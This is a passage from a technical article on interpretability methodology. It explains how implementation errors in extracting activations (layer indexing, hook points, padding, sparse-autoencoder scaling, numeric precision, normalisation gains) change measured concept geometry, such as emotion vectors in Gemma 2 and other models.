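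| Input | Exact GELU | Tanh approximation | SiLU | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.7 | −0.00936 | −0.00889 | −0.170 | 0 |
| −1 | −0.15866 | −0.15881 | −0.269 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.84134 | 0.84119 | 0.731 | 1 |
| 2.7 | 2.69064 | 2.69111 | 2.530 | 2.7 |

The two GELU formulas differ by at most about 0.0005, with the largest gaps near 2.7 and −2.7. At an input of 1, bfloat16 rounds both results to the same number. At −2.7, the gap is 5 per cent of the output because the output is small. Confusing GELU with SiLU causes a much larger error, which at −1 is about 700 times the error from confusing the two GELU formulas.

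In an MLP with 3,072 hidden units, the size used in the smallest GPT-2, the wrong GELU formula can move the vector of hidden units by at most 0.026. This error is small but systematic, so averaging over many texts won't reliably remove it. It also looks like rounding noise when someone compares the outputs with the developer's, but repeating the comparison in 32-bit precision distinguishes the two.

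### The model behind the file

Activations saved under the same model name can differ because developers sometimes correct a model after publishing it. Google corrected the attention scale of Gemma 2 9B, for example, so vectors saved before and after that change come from slightly different computations. Hollowell therefore listed a specific revision for each of his six Gemma 2 models and verified the downloaded weight files. When he re-extracted the base 27B model's vectors, all 24 of his checks matched the earlier results to about one part in a billion.

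Confusing the base and instruction-tuned versions of a model is harder to notice, because their vectors have the same shape and similar geometry. In Hollowell's nine comparisons between models, the tables of pairwise cosines agree at 0.992 to 0.996. Someone who loaded the wrong version could take such a score as confirmation that the file was right. Hollowell also measured agreement within each model by resampling the stories for each emotion and recomputing the vectors. In every model, 95 per cent of the resampled pairs agreed at 0.9976 or higher. A researcher needs this figure to recognise that 0.995 is too low for two samples from the same model.

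Other measurements distinguish the two versions more clearly. Hollowell measured how strongly each emotion vector from the tuned 9B model matched the activations of both versions on 500 neutral dialogues. The average readings for the 171 emotions correlated at 0.9993 between the two versions. After he subtracted each version's mean activation, the correlation was −0.121.

The wrong version of a model may be good enough for some purposes. Google applied sparse autoencoders trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B to text written by the tuned version. Replacing the model's activations with the autoencoders' reconstructions did little harm to next-token prediction, only slightly more than with autoencoders trained on the tuned version. The gap in reconstruction error was larger.

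### Layer numbers

TransformerLens counts the first block's output as layer 0, while Hugging Face's list of hidden states has the embeddings at entry 0, so layer $N$ in TransformerLens corresponds to entry $N+1$ in Hugging Face's list. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) compares emotion vectors from twelve models in six families. Jeong used TransformerLens for eight of the models and Hugging Face's software for the other four, shifting the index by one for those four. To check the shift, Jeong ran Llama 3.2 3B through both programs and found that the vectors at layer 11 had a cosine similarity of 0.999998.

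The rule holds at layer 11, in the middle of a 28-layer model, but not at the last layer. TransformerLens returns the raw stream at layer 27, while Hugging Face applies the final normalisation before returning entry 28. A check on one middle layer would not reveal this difference.

Giving a layer's position as a percentage of depth can also cause mistakes. Jeong gives the chosen layer of Llama 3.2 3B as 39.3 per cent of the model's depth, which is 11 divided by 28. A reader who converts the percentage back to 11 and takes entry 11 of Hugging Face's list gets the output of layer 10.

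Studies that number layers differently can appear to conflict. Zhang and Zhong (2025) trained classifiers to recognise emotions from a model's activations, and at layer 0 the classifiers performed at chance. In Hollowell's 2B and 9B models, the vectors at layer 0 already place the median emotion's own word in the top 10,000 tokens. But Zhang and Zhong's layer 0 is the embedding of the last token, before any block has run, whereas Hollowell's is the output of the first block. Zhang and Zhong's result should instead be compared with Hollowell's analysis of the embedding table, where the correlation with human ratings of pleasantness is about 0.48 to 0.51. Even there, Hollowell averages the embeddings of all tokens from the 50th onward, which can combine the emotional associations of many words, while Zhang and Zhong use only the last token.

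### What a shift of one layer can do

Hollowell deliberately compared layers 17 and 18 in Gemma 2 2B as a robustness check, and the comparison shows how much a one-layer difference can change a result. The choice of layer also affects his significance tests and the comparison between tuned models.

| | 2B read at layer 17 | 2B read at layer 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Arousal correlation, 2B base | 0.499 | 0.656 |
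| Rise from 2B to 27B, base models | 0.168 | 0.012 |
| p value, registered test | 0.237 | 0.92 |
| p value, bootstrap | 0.00001 | 0.50 |
| Rise from 2B to 27B, tuned models | 0.215 | 0.119 |
| p value, registered test | 0.200 | 0.45 |
| p value, bootstrap | 0.000001 | 0.0004 |

The registered test treats the two correlations as if they came from different sets of emotions. The bootstrap, which Hollowell added later, resamples the 45 emotions that have human ratings and recomputes both correlations on the same sample, so it is more sensitive. At layer 17, the bootstrap strongly supports an effect of model size in both the base and the tuned models. Reading the 2B models one layer later removes that support in the base models and roughly halves the effect in the tuned ones.

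The correlation shifts by 0.157 at layer 18, which is more than seven times the standard deviation of 0.021 that Hollowell finds at layer 17 by resampling the stories, so the sampling of stories cannot explain the change. A likelier cause is how arousal is spread over the principal components. The second and third components together correlate with arousal at 0.725 to 0.750 in all six models, while the second component alone ranges from 0.363 to 0.668. If adjacent layers divide the same information differently between these two components, the correlation for the second component will jump even though the model represents arousal about equally well at both layers. Hollowell suggests measuring arousal over a band of layers in future work.

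A one-layer shift does much less damage elsewhere. In the base 27B model, the tables of pairwise cosines at layers 27 to 34 all agree with the layer 31 table at about 0.999, so confusing layer 31 with layer 30 would hardly change the table. The tables change faster near the end of the model, where the correlation between consecutive tables is 0.997 from layer 42 to 43, 0.909 from 43 to 44 and 0.980 from 44 to 45.

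An indexing error can hide the effect of a single neuron. In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) ask language models for a number within a range and study why they favour particular answers. They identify one influential neuron in Qwen3-4B as L29:8172, counting both layers and neurons from zero. When they set its activation to zero and asked for a number between 1 and 40, the share of replies that were 17 rose from 2 to 77 per cent. They also tried 100 random neurons with similarly large output weights, and none raised the paper's probability score for 17 by more than 0.003. A replicator who counted from one would edit a different neuron in the previous layer and would probably conclude that there was no effect.

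### Hook points

Two vectors from the same layer can still come from different places. Google trained sparse autoencoders at three places in each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B:

- the combined outputs of the attention heads, before the matrix that mixes them;
- the MLP's output, after the normalisation that follows it;
- the residual stream after the MLP's output has joined it.

In the 9B model, the combined head outputs have 4,096 numbers, while the residual stream and the MLP's output each have 3,584. If a researcher passes head outputs to an autoencoder for the residual stream, the program stops with an exception. If the researcher passes the MLP's output instead, the program runs. It also runs if the hook reads the MLP's output before its normalisation, or the residual stream between the attention block and the MLP. A check on the array's shape therefore catches only the first of these four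 mistakes.

### Start tokens, padding and position

Google left out start tokens, end tokens and padding when it collected activations for its autoencoders. An autoencoder that was not trained on start tokens may reconstruct their activations poorly, so a researcher who keeps those tokens could find features that reflect the poor reconstruction rather than the text.

Including the start token can also distort a difference-of-means vector. The attention mask prevents the start token from seeing later tokens, so its activation $s$ is the same in every text. Adding it to an average $m$ over $n$ other tokens gives

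$$\frac{nm+s}{n+1} = m + \frac{s-m}{n+1}.$$

The start token's activation $s$ gets more weight in the mean over a short text than over a long one. If the texts for two concepts are equally long, $s$ cancels when the researcher subtracts one mean from the other. If they have 99 and 199 other tokens, the difference contains $s/100 - s/200 = s/200$. If $s$ has a norm of 1,000, this term has a norm of 5 and a direction unrelated to either concept, so the difference would partly reflect text length.

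Padding can make code read the activation of the wrong token. If four padding tokens follow a 12-token text, the last position in the array is padding, and code that treats it as the final token of the text gets a meaningless vector. Padding on the left avoids this problem but breaks any rule that counts from the beginning of the array. With 30 padding tokens on the left, position 50 in the array holds the 20th token of the text, so a script meant to average from the 50th token onward, as Hollowell does, would start 30 tokens too early.

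A missing start token changes the model's input. Later tokens can no longer attend to the start token, so their activations may change even if the researcher selects the right positions.

### Prompts and summaries

The table shows how much reasonable protocols can differ. It covers the emotion vectors Hollowell extracted from Gemma 2, two pipelines from Jeong, and the activations Google used to train its base-model autoencoders.

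| | Gemma 2 emotion vectors | Small models reading passages | Small models writing stories | Gemma 2 autoencoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | stories by Claude, no chat template | short third-person passages | the model's own stories, with a chat template | text like that used in pretraining |
| Tokens | average from the 50th onward | last token before any padding | one token halfway through the generated text | all except start, end and padding |
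| Layer | two thirds of the depth | the layer where the emotions differ most | the middle layer | every layer in 2B and 9B, three in 27B |
| Number format | bfloat16 | float16 | float16 or 8-bit integers | float32 |

Applying vectors loaded from one column to activations from another mixes different conditions. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sofroniew and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.83 between the emotion profiles of the base and trained versions on neutral prompts. Hollowell found 0.997 or higher at all three Gemma sizes. He says the results can't be compared directly, because Sofroniew and colleagues read one token, the colon after the word "Assistant", whereas he averaged over all tokens from the 50th onward in a different set of dialogues. The lower correlation for Claude therefore does not establish that training changed it more.

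When Google trained autoencoders for the tuned Gemma 2 9B, it placed the chat template's usual markers for the user's and model's turns around each document. It excluded the user marker from training because its tokens have much longer activation vectors than the others. A researcher who averages activations over the whole prompt would include these long vectors in the mean.

Saved summaries need a description of the formula used to compute them, as well as the text. Huang and Liu rank neurons partly by a score that can be positive or negative for each prompt. An earlier version of their procedure averaged the absolute values of these scores, while the corrected version takes the absolute value of their average. A neuron with scores of 3 and −3 gets 3 under the old formula and 0 under the new one. After the correction, neuron L29:8172 ranked 31st on this score, too low to enter their shortlist.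 It still entered because it ranked first on a separate gradient-based score, and it remained the strongest neuron when they intervened on the candidates. They did not repeat the corrected search for the other two models, so the neurons selected in those models still depend on the old formula.

### The scale that an autoencoder expects

Google's sparse autoencoders set a feature to zero unless its value exceeds a learned threshold, so the scale of the input affects which features are active.

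During training, Google divided the activations by a constant $C$ so that their mean squared length was 1. With $W$ and $b$ for the encoder's weights and bias, $c$ for the decoder's bias and $\theta$ for the thresholds, the features of a raw activation $x$ were

$$f(x) = \mathrm{JumpReLU}_{\theta}\big(W(x/C - c) + b\big),$$

where JumpReLU is the function that applies the thresholds. Before releasing the autoencoders, Google moved the constant into the parameters:

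$$f'(x) = \mathrm{JumpReLU}_{C\theta}\big(Wx + Cb - CWc\big).$$

The new features are $C$ times as large as the old ones, and Google multiplied the decoder's bias by $C$ to match. Users can therefore pass in raw activations.

Someone who knows only the training procedure might divide by $C$ again, which makes the text appear to have too few active features. Suppose $C$ is 100, the biases are zero, the original threshold is 2 and $Wx$ is 500 for one feature. In the released version, the threshold is 200, so the feature is active. Dividing by $C$ again reduces the 500 to 5, and the feature switches off. The opposite mistake is to pass raw activations to an autoencoder that expects them divided by $C$, which makes the text appear to have too many active features. A feature with a raw value of 50 should be inactive, because dividing by $C$ gives 0.5, which is below the threshold of 2. Without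 the division, 50 exceeds the threshold and the feature switches on.

Other projects use different scales. For example, Conerly and colleagues, whom Google cites for a similar method, scale the activations to a mean length of $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the model's width. For Gemma 2 9B, this is about 60 times the length that Google used in training.

Google also released transcoders for Gemma 2 2B, small networks that predict an MLP's output from its input. They take the input after normalisation but without the gains, so Google tells users to load the model with folding switched on. But Hollowell switched folding off for his emotion vectors. A researcher who follows his settings and then applies a transcoder would pass in vectors that have the correct shape but still contain the gains.

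### Rounding and hardware

The 16-bit format float16 cannot represent numbers above 65,504, while bfloat16 covers nearly the range of 32-bit numbers but keeps fewer digits than float16. Hollowell got invalid values from Gemma 2 27B in float16, probably because of overflow, since the residual stream's vectors are long at layer 31 and one of their coordinates is far larger than the rest. He switched to bfloat16 because the full 32-bit computation did not fit on his 80-gigabyte accelerator. Jeong reports that the base version of Gemma 3 1B also became numerically unstable in float16, after the layer used in the analysis.

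In the study of six models, Hollowell compared bfloat16 and 32-bit vectors for individual stories. Their mean cosine similarity was at least 0.999994 at each model size, so the two vectors differed on average by at most about 0.35 per cent of their length.

Changing the accelerator had a similar effect. Accelerators can add the same numbers in different orders, which can change the rounding. Vectors from the 9B and 27B base models changed by a few parts in a thousand when Hollowell extracted them again on a newer accelerator. He also extracted 6,840 story vectors twice on one accelerator, stopping the model at the chosen layer in one run and letting it finish in the other. The results were identical to the last bit, so stopping early did not cause any of the variation. He concludes that a cosine for a single story is reliable to about four decimals on one accelerator and about three across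 two accelerators.

These limits apply to individual story vectors. Averaging reduces the part of the noise that varies between stories, but subtracting the overall mean shortens the vectors and makes any remaining noise relatively larger. Hollowell did not calculate the combined effect on his final results.

The noise can be concentrated in one coordinate. Hollowell examined the vectors whose bfloat16 and 32-bit versions agreed least. The most affected coordinate accounted for 7 per cent of the difference in the 2B model, 3 per cent in the 9B model and 97.6 per cent in the 27B model, where it was coordinate 4140. This coordinate has far larger values than the others, and rounding errors grow with the size of a number. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.0625 apart near 10, but 64 apart between 8,192 and 16,384. Coordinate 4140 can also distort cosines without any rounding.

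All these differences are tiny compared with the change from layer 17 to layer 18 in the 2B model, so more precise arithmetic would not have made the arousal result more robust.

### Low agreement between extraction methods

Two extractions from the same model can differ much more than bfloat16 rounding would suggest. In an earlier 2026 study, Jeong compared two ways to obtain emotion vectors from nine small models. In the comprehension method, the model reads a passage about an emotion. In the generation method, it writes a story, and the researcher saves an activation from partway through. The results were very different, and Jeong attributed the difference mainly to the method.

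That comparison changed two things at once for the largest models. To save memory, Jeong had run Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B in INT8, which stores weights as 8-bit integers, while the smaller models used float16. To separate the possible causes, the later study ranked the pairs of emotions by cosine similarity in each extraction and measured the rank correlation between two extractions, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

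| What differed between the extractions | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension or generation | 0.091 | 0.355 |
| Eight settings within the generation method | about 0.02–0.03 | about 0.02–0.03 |
| float16 or INT8, with the settings matched | 0.215 | 0.527 |

The eight settings were the number of prompts, the number of samples, random or deterministic generation, the maximum length, the token position, the layer, the use of a chat template, and the method of centring and normalising the vectors. Both extractions used generation, but differences in these settings nearly eliminated the agreement, so the label "generation" is not enough to identify a comparable set of vectors. The combined figure doesn't show which setting matters most.

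By contrast, when Jeong applied one comprehension pipeline to five model families, the rank correlations between families were 0.74 to 0.92. In this study, changing the pipeline reduced agreement more than changing the model did, so it is risky to attribute a difference between two published sets of vectors to the models.

Matching the settings in Jeong's comparison of float16 and INT8 isolates the number format as the original cause of the disagreement, but the model still writes its own stories. A small numerical change can alter one word, and every later word may then change too, so the correlations of 0.215 and 0.527 probably include the effect of different texts. Hollowell's comparison of bfloat16 and 32-bit vectors removes that effect by using the same stories in both formats, but those formats are also closer to each other than float16 and INT8. Running float16 and INT8 on a fixed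 set of stories would show how much of the disagreement Jeong found comes from rounding alone.

The matched pipeline may also have used few distinct stories. It collected 50 samples per emotion from five templates, with deterministic text generation. Unless something else changed between runs, repeating a template would produce the same story, so each emotion would have only five distinct stories. The comparison covers 20 emotions, which form 190 pairs. Even if the pairs were independent, the uncertainty of a correlation near zero would be about 0.07, so the difference between 0.03 and 0.09 in Mistral may be noise.

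Comparing the earlier INT8 results directly with newer float16 results would also mislead, because according to Jeong it overstates the similarity for Mistral and understates it for Llama. No single correction would therefore work for both. Jeong separated the effects of method, settings and precision only in these two instruction-tuned models, and the size of each effect in other models is unknown.

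## How these errors change measurements of concept geometry

Whether an extraction error matters depends on what the researcher measures. For example, multiplying every activation vector by 2 doubles the vectors' lengths but doesn't change the angles between them. Most errors in analysis code transform the vectors in one of four ways, or a combination of them, and we can use algebra to work out which measurements each one changes.

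### Four kinds of transformation

- A common factor multiplies every activation by the same positive number. This happens if someone divides the input of Google's autoencoders by the training constant a second time.
- A rotation keeps all lengths and angles but expresses the vectors in different coordinates.
- Unequal gains multiply each coordinate by its own number, which is the same for every token. Leaving out or doubling the RMSNorm offset has this effect.
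- A factor that varies by token multiplies each activation by its own positive number, as RMSNorm's division does.

Normalising a state twice scales its dimensions by unequal gains and the whole state by a factor that varies by token. Hooking a normalisation layer's output instead of its input does the same.

A converted model could store its residual stream in rotated coordinates and still make the same predictions, although none of the documented errors is a rotation. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), a paper on collaborative training, relies on such changes of coordinates. Its method first moves the normalisation gains into the next weight matrix, because each gain scales a single coordinate.

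A wrong attention scale changes how much information each token receives from the others, and later layers process the result nonlinearly. The error therefore fits none of the four descriptions and can affect every measurement discussed here.

A common factor, a rotation and unequal gains all multiply every activation by one matrix $A$. The same matrix then multiplies the mean for each concept and the overall mean, so a difference-of-means vector $v$ becomes $Av$. The dot product of two concept vectors becomes

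$$(Au)\cdot(Av) = u^{\top}A^{\top}A\,v.$$

If an error multiplies two concept vectors $u$ and $v$ by a matrix $A$, their dot product becomes $u^{\top}A^{\top}Av$. If $A$ scales every coordinate by a common factor $c$, the dot product is multiplied by $c^2$, which cancels in the cosine. If $A$ is a rotation, $A^{\top}A$ is the identity matrix, so the dot product and cosine stay the same. If $A$ scales the coordinates by separate gains $a_1, \dots, a_d$, the dot product becomes $\sum_i a_i^2 u_i v_i$. This weights each coordinate by its squared gain, which usually changes the cosine.

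Principal components are computed from the covariance matrix $S$ of the concept vectors. If an error multiplies the vectors by a matrix $A$, the covariance becomes $ASA^{\top}$. Scaling every vector by the same factor $c$ multiplies all the variances by $c^2$, so each component's share of the total variance stays the same. A rotation turns the axes together with the vectors, so each concept keeps its position along each axis. Unequal gains across coordinates can change the axes, their shares of the variance and their order.

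A scaling factor that varies by token preserves the direction of each activation but changes how much each token counts in an average. It can therefore change any measurement of concept vectors.

| Measurement | Common factor | Rotation | Unequal gains | Factor varies by token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between two single activations | same | same | changes | same |
| Cosine between two concept vectors | same | same | changes | changes |
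| Variance shares of principal components | same | same | change | change |
| Table of pairwise cosines | same | same | changes | changes |
| Clusters (k-means, same starting points) | same | same | may change | may change |
| Vector lengths | all change in proportion | same | change | change |
| Accuracy of a linear probe trained on the new vectors | same | same | may stay the same | may change |
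| Accuracy of an existing probe | may change | changes | changes | may change |
| Cosine with a correctly extracted concept vector | same | changes | changes | changes |

These are general results, and a particular set of vectors can escape a change.

Some researchers build similarity tables from dot products instead of cosines. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) does so and compares two tables by the Pearson correlation of their off-diagonal entries. Multiplying all the vectors by a common factor or rotating them together also leaves this correlation unchanged. But rescaling each finished concept vector separately, for instance to length 1, changes the dot products without changing the cosines.

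Some comparisons between models deliberately allow for a rotation. To predict the emotion vectors of Gemma 2 27B from those of Gemma 2 2B, Hollowell fitted a map that could rotate or reflect the whole set and scale it uniformly, but could not stretch individual directions. He fitted it on four fifths of the emotions at a time. Each of the 171 predictions was closest to the correct emotion's vector, with a median cosine of 0.972. Rotating either model's coordinates would not affect this result, but scaling them by unequal gains could.

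A scale factor is harmless only if all the vectors in a comparison share it. Vectors from different layers usually don't, because the residual stream gets longer with depth. Reblitz-Richardson had to correct an earlier published paper for this reason. The paper reported that a fragility score was 7 to 15 times as high in late layers as in early ones. When each layer's activations had the same root mean square, the ratio fell to about 2. The score had also appeared to decline from 18.3 to 4.7, but the corrected values were about 13.8 and 15.0. The code worked as intended, but the score depended on the length of the activations.

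### One coordinate with a large gain

The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, so their cosine is 0. A gain of (10, 1) turns them into (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their dot product is now 99 and each squared length is 101, which gives a cosine of 0.98. The angle between them has shrunk from 90 to about 11 degrees. With a gain of $(a, 1)$, the cosine is

$$\frac{a^2-1}{a^2+1},$$

so a gain of 2 already raises it to 0.6. A gain of 82.5, the largest in Gemma 2 27B's final normalisation layer, raises it to 0.9997.

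The same gain of (10, 1) gives the orthogonal vectors (1, 1) and (−1, 1) a cosine of −0.98. A dominant coordinate therefore makes concepts look nearly identical if they have the same sign there and nearly opposite if they don't. Raw activations all look alike when the coordinate's mean is far from zero, because they mostly share a sign. Difference-of-means vectors add up to zero in every coordinate, so some are positive in the dominant one and others negative, which splits them into two groups.

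Suppose four concepts lie at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Each axis holds half the variance, and k-means with two clusters can split the concepts left-right or top-bottom equally well. After a gain of (10, 1), the first axis holds 99 per cent of the variance and the left-right split fits best.

Different models can look alike for the same reason. Suppose a second model has the same four vectors, but with the third and fourth concepts swapped. The two models' tables of cosines correlate at −0.5. Applying a gain of (10, 1) to both models raises the correlation above 0.999, because they have the same first coordinate for each concept, and that coordinate now determines almost every cosine. If the models' dominant coordinates separated the concepts differently, the distortion could make similar models look different.

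The two offset errors affect dominant coordinates in opposite ways. In a model with correct gains of 82.5 and 1.1, leaving out the offset multiplies the high-gain coordinate's contribution to dot products, relative to the low-gain one, by about 118. Doubling the offset divides it by about 3.6. A reversed sign alone doesn't affect pairwise cosines, because the squared gain is the same. If every stored weight were −0.5, leaving out the offset would reverse every coordinate and therefore every logit, but it would not change the cosines.

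### Why a probe can keep its accuracy

A linear probe computes $p \cdot x + b$ and classifies an activation by the sign of the result. If unequal gains multiply coordinate $i$ by $a_i$, a probe with weights $p_i/a_i$ gives the same output as the original probe gave on the unscaled activations, provided no gain is zero. Retraining can therefore find an equally accurate probe. In the example, the sign of the second coordinate still separates (1, 1) from (1, −1) after the gains raise their cosine to 0.98.

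Retraining may not produce that equivalent probe. With 4,608 coordinates and a few hundred training texts, many probes classify every training text correctly, and the scale of the coordinates can influence which one training reaches. Regularisation, which penalises large weights, makes the choice depend directly on scale. With a gain of 10, the probe needs only a tenth of the original weight on that coordinate. If the penalty is on squared weights, the penalty for using the coordinate is a hundredth as large, so the probe will tend to rely on it more.

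*LLM Microscope* (2025) reports virtually identical performance for classifiers trained on the original hidden states and on standardised ones, in which each coordinate has its mean subtracted and is then divided by its standard deviation. This rescaling was deliberate, but an error that multiplied the coordinates unequally could also leave performance almost unchanged and so go unnoticed. Good classifier accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the angles between the vectors are right.

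A fixed readout is much more sensitive to missing normalisation than a retrained one. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) applied a fixed readout to the output of the last block of T5, an older Google language model. Applying the model's final normalisation before the readout improved recovery by 38.22 points. The unnormalised state had not lost any information, because normalising it reproduced the model's final state exactly. Recovery was lower without normalisation because the readout was built for a different scale in each coordinate.

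Dividing each activation by its own length can remove information that a probe uses. If two texts have activations of (1, 1) and (3, 3), a probe can separate them by the length of their activations, but RMSNorm's division turns both into (1, 1).

### Averages of normalised states

*Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that every output of RMSNorm lies on an ellipsoid whose shape depends only on the gains. The average of different points on an ellipsoid lies inside it, so RMSNorm could not output the average of several different normalised states.

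The direction can change as well as the length. For example, if two tokens have activations (10, 0) and (0, 2) and all gains are 1, their average is (5, 1), which normalises to about (1.39, 0.28). If the code normalises before averaging, the tokens become (1.41, 0) and (0, 1.41), and their average is (0.71, 0.71). The cosine between the two results is 0.83.

Suppose those two tokens represent one concept, and (6, 0) and (0, 6) represent another. The raw means are (5, 1) and (3, 3), so the difference-of-means vectors are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). After normalisation, both concepts have the same two activations, so both difference-of-means vectors are zero.

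In general, if each activation $x$ gets its own factor $s$, the new mean is

$$\overline{s x} = \bar{s}\,\bar{x} + \mathrm{Cov}(s, x),$$

where the last term holds the covariance between the factor and each coordinate. Even without that term, the average factor $\bar{s}$ may differ between concepts, and then subtracting the overall mean no longer removes what all the texts have in common. Suppose the shared component has a length of 1,000 and a concept differs from it by a vector of length 20. If that concept's average factor is 1 per cent above the overall average, a remainder of about 10 stays in the shared direction, half the length of the concept's own vector.

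Averaging normalised states can still be a reasonable choice. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) points out that the length of the residual stream does not affect attention and MLP blocks, so the normalised copies are closer to what those blocks receive. But a researcher who computes an average for each entry in Hugging Face's list of hidden states will average raw states at most layers and normalised states at the last, and may mistake the difference for a property of the model.

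Rescaling a normalised state to its usual length does not restore its original direction. *The Elephant in the Question* (2026) inserted hidden states into the image-generating part of three models that handle both text and images. States that had passed through the final RMSNorm, including its gains, scored 0.140 for recovering the intended concept, against 0.467 for the paper's own method. Rescaling them raised the score only to 0.183. The improvement came from Show-o2, whose image generator takes normalised states as input anyway, while scores in the other two models stayed low.

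### Dominant coordinates in published measurements

Real models can have a dominant coordinate without any error. In *All Bark and No Bite* (2021), Timkey and van Schijndel found that a few coordinates with high variance and means far from zero completely dominate cosine similarity in transformer language models. They describe three remedies:

- standardising every coordinate;
- subtracting the mean and removing the top few principal components;
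- ranking each vector's coordinates by size and correlating the ranks, so that an extreme value counts only as the highest or lowest rank.

Reblitz-Richardson measured how much such coordinates distort comparisons in three models by drawing random directions with the same covariance as each model's activations and computing the cosines between them. The effective number of dimensions in the table is $(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$, where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along principal component $i$. It is 1 if a single component has all the variance.

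| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance in the largest coordinate | 59% | 32% | 1.4% |
| 95th percentile of the cosine between random directions, ignoring sign | 0.995 | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Effective number of dimensions | 1.0 | 1.5 | 43 |
| The same after standardising | 39 | 89 | 94 |

The vectors that Reblitz-Richardson extracted from Qwen for ethics and morality had a cosine of 0.90. This is weak evidence that the two concepts are related, because random directions in Qwen often have an even higher cosine. The same value would be unusually high in OLMo.

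An effective dimension of 1.0 means that one component holds practically all the variance, but Qwen's largest coordinate holds only 59 per cent. The two figures are compatible if several other coordinates vary with the largest one. In that case, removing the largest coordinate alone would not solve the problem. The two figures may also come from different samples.

The distortion can also depend on the token position. Llama's dominant coordinate affects the tokens of the request but not the marker just before the model's answer, where Reblitz-Richardson looked for the decision to refuse. At that marker, standardising lowered the random baseline only from 0.148 to 0.114.

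Standardising itself scales dimensions unequally, and its effect varies between sets of texts. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) ranked cosine similarities before and after standardising and correlated the two rankings. For LLaMA2, the correlation was 0.960 on one set of English sentences and 0.650 on another. In the paper's other 18 comparisons, it ranged from 0.860 to 0.976.

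Standardising can also flatten a direction that the model uses. Reblitz-Richardson measured how strongly the refusal direction overlaps with directions for moral content, and the result depended on the remedy even without any coding error. The overlap was higher than that of control directions after standardising (0.20 against 0.10), but lower after removing the dominant directions (0.21 against 0.45 to 0.55).

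### The negative correlation in Gemma 2 9B

Hollowell's profile for each base and tuned version of Gemma 2 contains one reading for each of 171 emotions, averaged from cosines over 500 neutral dialogues. Centring lowered the correlation between the base and tuned 9B profiles from 0.9993 to −0.121, and a few coordinates explain the drop. The centred profiles still correlated at 0.833 for 2B and 0.954 for 27B.

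With $\hat{p}_e$ for the emotion vector and $\hat{x}_j$ for the activation on dialogue $j$, both scaled to length 1, the average for emotion $e$ is

$$\frac{1}{500}\sum_{j=1}^{500} \hat{p}_e\cdot\hat{x}_j = \hat{p}_e \cdot m, \qquad m = \frac{1}{500}\sum_{j=1}^{500}\hat{x}_j.$$

The whole profile therefore depends on one vector, $m$. Its length is about 0.94 before centring, because the dialogues' activations all point in nearly the same direction, and about 0.02 after.

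Centred activations average zero, so any nonzero average after normalisation comes from dividing them by their different lengths, as with the averages of normalised states. In one dimension, the centred values 3, −1, −1 and −1 average 0, but dividing each by its absolute value gives 1, −1, −1 and −1, which average −0.5. The centred profile is a projection onto this small nonzero average, which a few high-variance coordinates can dominate.

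Hollowell confirmed that they do in the 9B model. Excluding the coordinate with the highest variance raised the correlation from −0.121 to 0.77, and excluding the top two raised it to 0.92. Excluding the 20 highest-variance coordinates of each version, 21 in total because most were shared, raised it to 0.96. Excluding 21 random coordinates never had this effect in 200 attempts. The remaining profiles were also stable, since those from two halves of the dialogues correlated at 0.975 in the base version and 0.983 in the tuned one.

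The correlation of −0.121 is therefore poor evidence that tuning rearranged how the 9B model represents emotions in general. It may still reflect a real change in a few coordinates, but Hollowell does not explain why those coordinates differ. An error that enlarged one coordinate in only one version of the model could produce a similar correlation.

Excluding a dominant coordinate doesn't always help. In the base 27B model, coordinate 4140 accounted for 13.8 per cent of a change in the emotion geometry at the last layers, more than any other coordinate, but leaving it out reduced the agreement between those layers.

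### When a method choice has the same effect

In his main analysis, Hollowell computed the principal components from all 171 emotions and then compared the second component with human arousal ratings for 45 of them. In a preregistered check, he recomputed the components from those 45 emotions alone. The third component now matched arousal best in all six models, with correlations of 0.67 to 0.77. The arousal information was still there, but anyone who looked only at the second component would have concluded that it was much weaker.

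The second and third components had nearly equal variance, so a small change can reverse their order. If two directions have variances of 10 and 9.9, enlarging the second coordinate by 1 per cent raises its variance to 10.1 and ranks it above the other. When Hollowell resampled the 45 emotions 1,000 times, arousal appeared on the second component in 25 to 36 per cent of the samples, depending on the model.

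Using other collections of human ratings, he found that the number of emotions was not the only influence.

| Source of ratings | Emotions | Models in which arousal best matches the second component |
|---|---|---|
| Russell and Mehrabian | 45 | 0 of 6 |
| NRC-VAD, the same emotions | 45 | 0 of 6 |
| NRC-VAD, all it covers | 161 | 5 of 6 |
| Warriner and colleagues, the same emotions where rated | 42 | 2 of 6 |
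| Warriner and colleagues, all they cover | 126 | 2 of 6 |

Part of the apparent move also arises because the main analysis tested whether the second component correlates with arousal, while the check identified the component that correlates best. In the tuned 2B model, the second component computed from all 171 emotions correlates with arousal at only 0.363, but the second and third together reach at least 0.725. If these two components are roughly uncorrelated across the rated emotions, the third must correlate with arousal at about 0.63, so it would have matched arousal better than the second in this model even with the full set.

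Both ways of choosing the emotions are legitimate, but the choice changes which component a researcher would label "arousal", and an incorrect gain could change it too. A researcher therefore cannot tell from the size of a change whether a bug caused it. Adding the final normalisation removed "guilt" from the top words for "guilty", although no bug was involved. A threefold error in attribution did not change Reblitz-Richardson's patching result, but the second normalisation in Ruscio and Thompson's code distorted several of their numbers and one of their conclusions.

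A large anomaly can also be a property of the model. Hollowell measured how well the tables of cosines at seven layers in the second half of each model correlated with one another. The average correlation was 0.949 in the base 27B model and 0.992 to 0.993 in the other five. The low value came entirely from the last layer, and without it the average rose to 0.994. Hugging Face's normalisation of the last hidden state is unlikely to explain this, because the geometry changes most between the third-last and second-last layers, before any final normalisation, and the tuned version shows a much milder change with the same code. Hollowell also extracted the last layer again from two new samples of stories, and the divergence appeared both times. It was therefore not an accident of one run or sample, although an error in the shared code would also have recurred.

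## Detecting an implementation error

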